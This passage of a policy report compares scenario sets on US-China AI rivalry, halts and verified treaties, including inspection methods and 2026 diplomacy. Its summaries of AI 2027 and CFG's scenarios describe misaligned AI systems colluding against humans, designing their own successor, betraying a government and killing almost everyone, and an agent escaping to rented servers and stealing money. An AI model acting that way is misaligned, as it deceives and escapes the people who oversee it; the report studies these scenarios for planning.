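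Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, doubts that the threat is credible. Neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify a war. There is also no obvious threshold at which to attack, so each side would watch the other with growing suspicion and might strike by mistake. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which kept the peace because neither superpower could profit from striking first, whereas MAIM depends on a constant readiness to strike first. In Root's first game, too, both countries would benefit from escaping mutual sabotage.

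Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, begins with formal commitments by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programs. They could add transparency, coordination against shared dangers such as AI-designed biological weapons, and restraint in how they use new capabilities. Better intelligence and defenses would reduce the fear of a surprise. The proposal depends on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one country total dominance. It would be much less reassuring if progress were sudden. It also doesn't limit the pace of development. The two countries could keep every commitment in the plan and still race, and Mazarr wants the United States to keep investing so that it doesn't fall decisively behind.

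## Scenario sets that include a halt or a deal

Civilian writers have described a halt or a US-China deal in more detail than defense-oriented bodies have. In one of their scenario sets, the preferred future is a worldwide halt. In another, the two countries make a deal that turns out to be a fraud, and in a third, a limited agreement leads to either a good ending or a bad one. Two technical documents on inspection cover much of what the scenarios leave out.

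### A halt as one of four responses

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, published in May 2025, describes four ways the world might respond to AI that far outperforms human experts. It rates each scenario for four dangers, including "lock-in", in which a harmful order such as a global dictatorship becomes permanent. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher wrote it partly for the US national security community. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began shifting from technical safety research toward policy in 2023.

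| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI everywhere, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | Washington races to superintelligence and tries to control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies lead, and governments mostly leave them alone | High | High | Mid | Mid |
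| Threat of Sabotage | Rivals slow each other by threatening to disable AI projects, much as in mutual assured AI malfunction | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These scenarios differ in what governments do about AI, so a halt was an obvious one to include. Each scenario is also a strategy, contrary to the British policy-off rule. Officials can still take the halt as given and test a budget or a weapons program against it, whether or not they would choose it.

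The off switch comes first. It consists of the technical tools, legal powers and institutions needed to find and shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere. Building it commits nobody to using it, so Barnett and Scher hope for support from people who worry about terrorism or instability but not about extinction. A halt could then have three stages:

1. **Acute risk mitigation.** Governments deal with an emergency, such as an AI that has escaped its developer's computers and is trying to gain power. The world can skip this stage by stopping before an emergency.
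2. **Short-term pause.** Dangerous development stops for months or years. If the United States has a large lead, it can stop alone and use the time to negotiate. If its lead is small, China has to stop too.
3. **Long-term moratorium.** The ban continues for years, perhaps decades, until researchers have good reason to think that they can proceed safely.

In the second stage, officials could rehearse deciding whether the United States should pause alone. A unilateral pause would show Beijing that Washington takes the danger seriously, but it would also use up the American lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so an American negotiator would have roughly that long to get a deal.

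Barnett and Scher conclude that the three strategies other than the halt appear to carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, and call them "reckless and dangerous". MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language version from 2026, calls a global halt the only sufficient response.

Barnett and Scher test the halt, the branch they favor, less strictly than the others. For the US National Project, they list seven difficult tasks, from keeping the American lead to preventing a seizure of power at home, and judge the strategy by the chance that one of them goes wrong. For the halt, they mostly rate a version that works. A treaty that collapsed after five years, with secret projects on both sides, would hardly deserve a "low" rating for the risk of war or loss of control.

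Whether a halt is safer than the present course depends on how likely it is to last and how dangerous its collapse would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lasting halt carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, a halt that collapses carries 30 percent, and the present course carries 25 percent. The halt is then safer if it has more than about an 18 percent chance of lasting. If a collapse would set off a frantic race with a 60 percent risk, the halt needs more than a 60 percent chance of lasting.

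Barnett and Scher describe the halt as hard to implement and "not a complete strategy", and they largely leave open how development would resume. Many of their roughly 400 research questions concern the off switch, including who should control it, how to avoid false alarms, and how to keep someone from using it to take power. These questions would be good subjects for scenarios, as would a halt that fails.

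### Deals that the AI systems arrange

*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a story with two endings. In the autumn of 2027, staff at a fictional American company, OpenBrain, find signs that their best system, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it has goals they didn't intend. A Chinese company, DeepCent, is two months behind. European leaders, India, Israel, Russia and China all demand a pause. A domestic American decision determines which ending follows. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4, in one ending to keep using Agent-4 and in the other to slow down.

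In the race ending, China asks for a pause in November 2027. Its leader fears that the United States could use AI to overthrow his government, and Chinese safety researchers have made him afraid of misalignment too. He offers unprecedented concessions, and most Americans favor negotiating, but the president refuses because the United States is winning. Neither RAND's eight futures nor Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds include a case where China is plainly willing to stop and the United States refuses.

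The two countries reach an agreement only in 2029, after an arms race that their AI systems have encouraged. The countries promise to end the buildup and use AI peacefully. The AI systems propose the central term, that a single successor called Consensus-1 will replace them both and will want both countries to flourish. The systems also help design Consensus-1. The Americans install it on their chips under international monitoring, and China follows a similar procedure.

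The deal is a sham because the two systems had already agreed to support each other against humans. Consensus-1 serves the systems' goals, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Neither government cheats, but monitors can confirm only which model is running on the chips, not its goals, and the diplomats have left its design to the systems that most needed checking. Better inspectors might have saved the treaty in RAND's Corked Bottle, but here the governments would have had to make a deal two years earlier, before they depended on AI for advice.

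The slowdown ending comes closer to an agreement between people. By December 2027, OpenBrain has given up its lead to build a safer system, but it has five times as much computing power as DeepCent. China wants a mutual slowdown and is considering war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss five options: doing nothing, going to war, pausing AI development, merging the two countries' research into one project, or creating an international regulator. Both countries have worked on ways to enforce the last three, but they do nothing because neither wants to be seen as giving in or is convinced that the technology can guarantee the other's honesty.

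Two months later, OpenBrain's new system suggests a compromise with China as one of three strategies, but the president chooses to try for victory instead. The two countries reach a deal later in 2028, and AI systems again do much of the work on it. The public treaty commits both countries to tamper-evident chips that run only permitted AI. China's still-misaligned system secretly betrays its own government in return for resources in deep space. The story ends with a highly federated world government and people settling the solar system. It teaches little about mutual restraint, since the peace depends on betraying one of the parties, though an American planner might count it as a success.

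Kokotajlo and colleagues title an appendix "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation", so it would be unfair to read that ending as their idea of a good treaty. In their scenario, talks fail in 2027 and deals follow in 2028 and 2029, but nobody signs a limit while humans still understand the systems it would cover.

AI Futures Project's sequel, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), narrows the gap a little. Government tests find that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, and the president has it shut down. For the first time, the US government seriously considers a pause with China, and it spends heavily on technology to verify that no large servers are doing AI research. Then US intelligence learns that China has pulled ahead, and catching up becomes the government's top priority. By the end, a superintelligence rules Earth and enforces a treaty that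 limits how much of space other AI systems may use.

### Diplomacy after a rogue AI

*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), includes a scenario called Diplomacy alongside four others, Plateau, Big AI, Arms Race and Take-off. Each has two endings. The paper's two main axes are whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or several lead development. The second is nearly the same as RAND's centralization axis, and neither concerns relations between states. Writers can therefore include cooperation even when they use axes of this kind.

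In Diplomacy, the turning point comes in late 2027, when an American AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers while trying to make quick profits for a user. The copies collect about $140,000, mainly through phishing and cryptocurrency theft, before the company and US Cyber Command shut them down. The damage is tiny, but the incident shows the public that an AI can escape. Governments can also build on a working group on verifying AI treaties, which came out of a summit the year before. China had no formal invitation to the summit, but many of its leading researchers attended.

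After Nova, countries pool money for safety research and make vague plans for a monitoring agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Companies then go back to building stronger AI. In February 2029, a cautious American company announces that it can't make its newest model safe to release. Its filters catch 95 percent of attempts to get around the safeguards, but a single successful attempt could help terrorists make a biological weapon. The company asks the American and Chinese governments to ban models above a certain level, including those that companies use only internally.

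The American and Chinese presidents agree to less than that. Companies in both countries may keep developing stronger models but may not release them to the public. Both governments will tighten security at data centers and ban open-source models trained with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. This deal is easy to verify because anyone can see whether a company has released a product. It does not restrict development inside laboratories and military programs, which is harder to see and worries both leaders more.

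In the ending called Licensed Utopia, researchers learn to detect and then prevent deception by AI. The United States, China, the European Union and dozens of other countries sign a treaty in 2031. Companies need a license to develop advanced AI, and even with one they may not exceed a set capability threshold. Licensed companies must accept audits and on-site inspections and pay a 25 percent tax, which the treaty countries share. The IAEA enforces the rules. Each year the members review the threshold, and a supermajority can raise it. The result is prosperous, but a few companies become very powerful and a country outside the treaty tries to steal a model.

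The other ending, Unstable Pause, begins with the same deal, but safety research falls behind, partly because the deal bars companies from releasing their best models. Foreign safety institutes and university researchers have to work on older ones that may be too weak to hide deception. Negotiators discuss extending the ban to internal development, but they doubt that tamper-resistant chips would stop a determined government. In July 2031, a new American president allows a twelve-month pilot of advanced research agents in secure government facilities. China does the same within days, and both militaries treat the pilots as a sprint.

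The pause weakens because Washington openly makes an exception and Beijing copies it. Neither government secretly breaks the agreement in either ending. Open exceptions are a more ordinary way for a treaty to fail than the immediate cheating in The Corked Bottle. The scenario gives officials specific decisions to prepare for, such as which outside researchers may study unreleased models and how to respond when one side announces a "temporary" exemption. A recommendation to limit public releases, without the scenario, would probably not have revealed the harm to safety research.

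Arms Race includes an agreement with heavier inspection. In July 2028, China proposes a pause in military AI, and the United States refuses because it can't verify one. One ending is a war over Taiwan. In the other, a blockade of Taiwan leads to a nuclear standoff, after which the United States agrees to pause some military AI programs if China does the same. Outside auditors work at major data centers and chip factories, with help from cameras and satellites.

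They soon struggle to tell ordinary use of AI from secret training, so governments restrict commercial AI, and markets fall further. The truce survives repeated accusations because neither side wants to escalate on evidence it can't confirm. Plateau has a smaller example of shared rules. After a wave of cyberattacks, the United States, the European Union and China pass matching laws against publishing large models. Three of CFG's five scenarios include some restraint that binds both superpowers.

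### What inspectors would count

CFG's story mentions auditors without describing their powers in detail. Scher and colleagues detail such powers in their draft agreement. Their coalition would start with the United States and China, which would sit on an executive council and could add other members. A technical body would coordinate inspections, but each of the two countries could also gather its own evidence, so neither would have to trust an international agency completely.

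Inspectors would mainly count chips. Training the strongest AI takes thousands of specialized chips, which are expensive and come from a concentrated supply chain. Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can try to check what the chips are doing. The draft measures a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and accept monitoring.
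- Below 10²², they need no permission.

The upper limit is low, at about a quarter of the operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would make an AI dangerous, and better methods will produce more capable AI with the same number of operations. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build AI for particular purposes, such as self-driving cars.

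The draft also forbids anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia data-center chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 16 chips would need about four years to reach the upper limit, which is why Scher and colleagues can allow small groups of chips. But they would reach the lower limit in about two weeks, so an owner could easily do some training that requires approval without getting it.

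Limiting computing power would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to use less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After five years, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 4 × 10²¹, which is below even the lower limit. Inspectors would then have to watch ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. The draft therefore bans research that would make general AI more capable or undermine verification. Governments would check compliance through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with the researchers, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

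The research ban is probably the hardest part to police, because a new algorithm may need only a few people and a whiteboard, while a data center needs a great deal of electricity. Scher and colleagues dislike the ban but think it is necessary. A treaty that limited only chips might still gain several years, and officials could treat it as a separate, milder branch.

### What a cheater could hide

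A government that wanted to cheat could start by not declaring some of its chips. Monitoring only new chips would leave the old ones available for a secret project, so Scher and colleagues want to find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and surprise inspections. Barnett and Scher add that some chips may be inside sensitive military sites, where inspectors would be especially unwelcome.

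A cheater could also spread one training run across many small sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, regard this as a serious problem and recommend tracking chips over searching for secret data centers. Suppose a government hid 100 groups of 16 chips, worth about $50 million in total, and connected them without losing speed. The chips could reach the draft's upper limit in about two weeks. Real connections would slow them down, but techniques for distributed training are improving.

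A state can use even known chips for forbidden purposes. Inspectors need to tell whether a chip is training a new AI or running an old one, and a state with expert engineers might disguise one as the other. Scher acknowledges in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, that distinguishing benign from dangerous AI activity is a challenge for any such treaty.

### Which methods exist now

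Scher and Thiergart think many AI agreements could be verified even if governments needed them very soon, provided that the countries had enough political will and let inspectors in. They also find that the vast majority of the verification approaches they survey need years of research first. These findings are compatible because physical access can often substitute for advanced technology.

| Method | What it could show | Main difficulty | Readiness |
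|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras in data centers | Declared chips stay where they are | The owner has to admit foreigners | Available now |
| Interviews and whistleblower programs | Whether staff are doing forbidden work | Employees may fear punishment | Available now |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | The chips can answer users but can't efficiently join a large training run | Inspectors need access to the hardware | Small changes to existing technology |
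| A secure processor attached to each chip | What the chip is doing, without exposing secrets | The owner may tamper with it | One version could be ready for existing chips in under two years |
| Chips that report their own location | Roughly where each chip is | Someone who extracts the chip's secret key can fake the location | Needs better chip security |
| Rerunning a sample of declared work | The owner's records are accurate | Both sides have to trust the same data center | Needs an early start |

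Choussat and Khoja (2026), of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, make the boldest case for what inspectors could do today. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies. The inspectors would read internal messages, computer code and records of chip use, question employees, and watch work in the data centers. Companies already collect most of this information, so the inspectors would mainly need permission to read it. They could then enforce rules that can't be checked by counting chips, such as a ban on AI systems that do AI research by themselves. The essay appeared in August 2026, a week after more than a thousand AI company employees asked the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

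Skeptics reply that no government would reveal so much, and that methods that protect secrets can't yet withstand tampering by a state. Choussat and Khoja answer that the secrets are leaking anyway, through spies, hackers and employees who change jobs. This is a good argument about algorithms that China can already steal, but it is less convincing about military uses of AI or information that would help an attacker disable a data center. A leader also gives up more than a follower when both disclose their work, so the American government would need to value the slowdown more than whatever secrets it still had.

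Several imperfect methods can work well together. If four independent methods each had a 30 percent chance of exposing a secret project in time, at least one would succeed about 76 percent of the time. That is more than enough to deter cheating in the previous section's illustrative game, where the threshold was one in three, but just short of the seven in nine (about 78 percent) needed when the prize for undetected cheating is much larger. In practice the methods wouldn't be fully independent, because a government that can deceive one group of inspectors has a better chance of deceiving the others.

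### A defense plan under the draft agreement

The draft is specific enough to test the plan described at the start of this report, in which the defense ministry buys computing power for an open-ended race. The ministry would have to place its AI chips in monitored facilities and give inspectors continuing access. It could run its existing models, but it could train new ones only with approved methods and would need approval for any training above the lower threshold. Its planners would have to decide which buildings foreigners could enter, how to separate AI chips from other secret equipment, and whether the remaining uses justified the purchase.

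They would also have to plan for enforcement. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and would let countries go further to disrupt a project heading for superintelligence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text, would oblige members to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against such projects in countries outside the treaty. Superpowers that cooperated in this way could therefore end up coercing other countries. If the violator were the United States or China, the same measures could start the war that the treaty was supposed to prevent.

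A country that openly left the agreement would still have its data centers and could move quickly. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and chip factories, which might force a violator to spend a decade or more rebuilding and give others time to respond. But the world would lose the AI it already uses, so they chose to keep the chips and rely on inspections. A military planner might well choose differently, and could write a second version of the branch to compare the two.

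Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI, risk exposing secrets, impose costs on industry and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also doubt that governments would sign it today, so they describe a series of steps that begins with openness and confidence-building. Each step could be its own scenario, and skeptical officials would find the early ones easier to take seriously.

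### When advocates write the branch

Advocates of a halt or a slowdown wrote several of these texts. Scher worked on MIRI's four scenarios, the verification study and the draft agreement, and MIRI says a halt offers the best hope of avoiding extinction. People with that view have reason to rate the halt generously and to be optimistic about inspections. Choussat and Khoja, for example, call their own proposal "straightforward and effective", although no country has let a rival's inspectors read its leading companies' messages.

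The groups also know one another. CFG thanks Kokotajlo for his help, along with Cass-Beggs and da Mota, who wrote the Canadian scenarios, and a RAND researcher. Scher and colleagues thank Kokotajlo too. These texts are therefore not independent sources when they agree that a dangerous AI could lead governments to cooperate.

A scenario is useful if it helps officials find out what their plans would need in that future, whoever wrote it. A planner who thinks a halt would be a mistake can take the draft agreement, keep its thresholds and inspectors, and change one assumption at a time. Inspectors might find 2,000 undeclared chips at a military base, a new algorithm might cut the cost of training by 90%, or an election might bring in a president who had promised to withdraw. If the agreement would fail in any of these cases, the planner has found a weakness that its authors might have preferred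 to leave out.

Scher and Thiergart had reason to present verification as ready, but they reported that most of it isn't. That concession also deserves more weight than their optimism, because it counts against their own case. It should worry officials who favor a treaty, and it gives skeptical officials a list of what to develop in case a later government wants one. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends both that Congress secure enough electricity to sustain American leadership in AI and that the US government use its talks with China to prepare verification measures.

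## How the sets compare and whether the exclusions are justified

Only two of the nine AI scenario sets below show the United States and China keeping a verified limit on AI without either side being deceived. Both come from civilian organizations. The table gives each set's most cooperative content and begins with the 1971 US Naval War College study for comparison.

| Set | Form of cooperation | Who takes part | Trigger | Verification | Ending | Label |
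|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval War College, 1971 | Arms limits, joint development in space and on the seabed | Rivals | Pollution, trade, destructive weapons | No scheme described | The agreement lasts | "Cooperative World" |
| RAND's eight futures | Arms control treaty; allied cooperation in another branch | Rivals; allies | Large AI accident | Patchy monitoring | Both rivals cheat | A halt to AGI |
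| First British set | Growing willingness to collaborate | Countries in general | Climate change, some harm from AI | None | Open | "AI Disappoints" |
| Second British set | Shared safety standards, red lines for military AI | Mainly allies; China not mentioned | Accidents and misuse | Compliance hard to confirm | Standards survive under suspicion | Top cooperation score |
| Canadian set | Mutual pause and joint control, in footnotes and a variant | Rivals | Fear of AGI or of tyranny | Not described for the pause | Prosperous if the pause holds | Hard to maintain |
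| Sullivan and Feldman | A limit on development, as a possible move in two worlds | Rivals | Shared fear of superintelligence | Difficult | Not described | "Plausible" but fragile |
| CNAS | Diplomatic channels | Rivals and allies | Risk of war or disaster | None | Not described | Warning against "unrealistic cooperation" |
| MIRI's four scenarios | Worldwide halt | Rivals and others | An emergency, or a decision to stop before one | Tools and institutions to find and stop projects | Lasts until research is safe | Preferred strategy |
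| *AI 2027* | A jointly built AI, or a treaty on permitted AI | Rivals | Arms race, advice from AI systems | Monitored chips | AI betrays both governments, or one | "Not a recommendation" (slowdown ending) |
| CFG's Diplomacy | Limits on public release, then licensing | Rivals and others | Escaped AI, then an unsafe model | Visible releases, later inspections | Lasts in one ending, erodes in the other | "Diplomacy" |

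Whether cooperation or restraint appears as a branch seems to depend more on what the branches are for than on whether the writers have a security mission. The naval officers had such a mission and still wrote a full cooperative world. MIRI's branches are responses to advanced AI, so a halt can be one of them. The Canadian and first British branches are problems that cooperation is meant to solve afterward. Nine sets are too few to prove this explanation.

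### Design choices that recur

Six choices remove or shrink cooperative futures in more than one set or branch:

- **Relative power as the outcome.** RAND sorts futures by which side gains power over the other, so a deal that benefits both has no cell of its own.
- **Axes of leaders and followers.** In Sullivan and Feldman's worlds, a China that has stopped under a treaty occupies the same position as a China that never tried to race.
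- **A capped cooperation scale.** Rivals still compete militarily at the top of the 2026 British scale, which stops short of a verified limit.
- **Capability tied to rivalry.** The three British branches with the most capable AI score 1 or 2 out of 5 for cooperation.
- **The policy-off rule.** The first British set leaves out new British policy and, with it, the international action that would make the future better.
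- **Cooperation only after a disaster.** Governments in The Corked Bottle and Augmented Growth act after accidents, so officials never see an agreement that leaders reached in time to prevent one.

Some of these choices have good reasons, and a single one rarely rules out cooperation. The problem comes when several coincide, as in Augmented Growth, where a disaster brings about the agreement, the scale is capped, and AI is only moderately capable.

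### The planners' defense

Defense ministries have good reason to prepare for the worst. A ministry that plans for a treaty may lose a war it didn't prepare for, which is worse than mostly wasting money on war plans that a treaty makes unnecessary. If a scenario set has room for only five futures, the dangerous ones should take priority.

This argument is weaker if the chance to sign a treaty is brief. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Zaidi and Dafoe describe 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. The shock of the atomic bomb led them to consider proposals that would normally have seemed naive. Under the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations, an international organization would have controlled the raw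 materials for bombs and held a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. Support for such proposals then eroded because of Cold War tensions, secrecy, domestic politics and concerns about sovereignty. A government that starts designing inspections only after such a shock may still be working on them when the opportunity passes.

Nuclear history also partly supports the skeptics. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a shared interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They don't expect a similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean. Their argument is a reason to give a treaty low odds today, and scenario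 writers can also use it to identify which conditions would have to change first.

Planners also worry that a cooperative scenario will encourage wishful thinking, because officials can skip the hard decisions if a treaty solves everything. But the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would still leave officials many hard decisions.

A set written for one government can reasonably judge the future by that government's interests. Those interests include avoiding a war or an AI that nobody controls, and agreements between other states affect them. Britain and Canada would have to adapt to a US-China treaty even if nobody had consulted them.

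These arguments justify giving most of a set to dangerous futures, but they don't justify leaving out a working agreement altogether. *The Code War* (2026), published for military readers in Small Wars Journal, goes further by arguing that the dangers of pursuing AGI require the United States and China to shift from competition to a cooperative arrangement that benefits both.

### How people judge plausibility

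Planners who leave out a treaty often do so because it seems implausible. Psychologists have found that how plausible an event seems depends partly on the story around it. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe an experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, although two events together can never be more likely than either alone. The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by supplying a cause.

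Race scenarios have often had the advantage of detail. They describe chip shortages, stolen models and a threatened Taiwan, while the treaty may get a few sentences. Readers may then find the treaty hard to believe because nobody has explained how it came about. The experiment also shows a risk for advocates of a treaty, since every detail they add makes their story less probable even as it becomes more convincing.

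Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine one of the candidates winning, and they then tended to expect that result. Scenario writers may therefore influence what readers expect even when they decline to assign probabilities. If seven of eight futures involve open rivalry and the eighth involves cheating, readers may see cheating as the normal result of a treaty. A set with only successful treaties would mislead them in the other direction.

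The length of the planning period matters too. Suppose officials see a 5 percent chance each year that Washington and Beijing will begin serious negotiations on a verified limit. If the years are independent, the chance that such talks begin at least once in ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Many defense programs last longer than a decade, so an official could reasonably call talks unlikely this year and still need a plan for them.

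### Can race scenarios help to cause a race?

Critics think race scenarios could do more harm than just leaving a gap in a plan. *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, examines the story that the United States and China are racing toward a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the winner could dominate everyone else. One of his co-authors on a later paper quotes him in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which calls that story a "dangerous fiction". The story is dangerous partly because it could become true by giving each country a reason to race.

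Ó hÉigeartaigh does consider it plausible that AI could one day let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely, in a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes. The paper's "dominance doctrine" is the expectation that the first country to build superintelligence will overpower its rivals. This doctrine assumes that the winner can control the system. People who share most of its forecasts but doubt this assumption arrive at the "extinction doctrine", in which everyone loses.

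The evidence that China is racing is mixed. According to Transformer, China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI plan, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 commits the country only to exploring paths to general AI, and Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power, as a state-led AGI project would need it to. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, has raised around $2 billion, compared with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI. But Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive has made AGI the company's primary objective.

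American companies had commercial reasons to promote the idea of a race. According to Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. *Against racing to AGI* notes that by 2024 a congressional commission was recommending a similar American program. Some critics and planners share a funder. The foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy has funded RAND and is Transformer's main funder.

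Some evidence suggests that such beliefs affect behavior. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the American AI Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Both teams believed that reaching AGI first would bring unimaginable power. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, which raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan.

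The simulation illustrates what people may do if they hold that belief, but it does not show whether the belief is true or whether scenario sets spread it. Speeches, lobbying and official strategies probably have more influence than think-tank scenarios, but scenarios could still reinforce the belief among the officials who write those strategies. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a Cambridge anthology from the Bennett School of Public Policy, shares this concern. It warns that the race framing can narrow political choices whether or not it is accurate, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

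A scenario set with only treaties would be as risky as one with only races if China turned out to be determined to win. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2017), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were already looking for framings that would encourage collaboration and responsible progress. A set can include both races and treaties, so that officials can prepare for a race without assuming that one has begun.

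### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

In June 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson saw "little sign" of an AI arms control agreement between the two countries (Ferguson 2026). He was right, and that is still true in December. But the two governments have gone further in other ways than many skeptics would have expected.

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who expected the AI talks agreed in May to give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a mechanism for reporting AI incidents that could affect national security. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) adds that President Trump had resisted calls to slow AI development because he thought a slowdown would help China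 catch up.

Both governments confirmed the incident channel after a summit in Washington later that month (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also planned to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The main uncertainty was what would count as an incident. Berkowitz found no clear threshold for using the channel and no clear rule about what each side would have to disclose (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

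Bessent announced the start of the dialogue in November, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent then announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. He said both that humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that neither country would launch a "major military operation" without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The second version is much narrower, since a drone could choose a target by itself during an operation that a general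 had approved. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

Competition continued throughout. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centers that Chinese companies rent. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

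### Statements, commitments and limits

Companies, employees and other governments also acted. Sorting the year's events by what they require makes it easier to see how close they come to a scenario of mutual restraint.

| Kind | Event in 2026 | Who is behind it | Content | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement or proposal | *Pacing the Frontier* letter, July | More than 1,100 AI company employees | Asks Washington to back an international effort on tools to pace automated AI development | None |
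| Statement or proposal | Amodei's proposals, November | The chief executive of Anthropic | A US law with mandatory risk assessments and power to block risky training | Outside tests and evaluators inside laboratories, if enacted |
| Statement or proposal | *Qiushi* essay, November | The Chinese Communist Party's theory journal | Warns that AI could threaten human survival | None |
| Statement or proposal | Shenzhen understanding, November | The United States and China | Human involvement in major military actions | None explained |
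| Statement or proposal | Manchester Compact, November | Britain | Human oversight and disclosure of risks and incidents | Independent checks, still to be negotiated |
| Voluntary commitment | Incident channel, September | The United States and China | A channel for communicating about AI incidents | None published |
| Voluntary commitment | White House accord, September | Six American companies | Internal safety teams | Outside auditors |
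| Voluntary commitment | Paris Call, November | Six countries and ten companies | Shared alerts about serious incidents | Outside testing "where appropriate" |
| Verified limit | None | | | |

The White House accord has the most concrete checks. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. These terms could make companies more careful, but they don't cap what anyone may build or bind China.

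The signatories of the Paris Call include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call has no deadlines or common risk limits. Britain will pursue the Manchester Compact during its G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to involve more of the major powers. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact could include both rivals, but it is still only a proposal.

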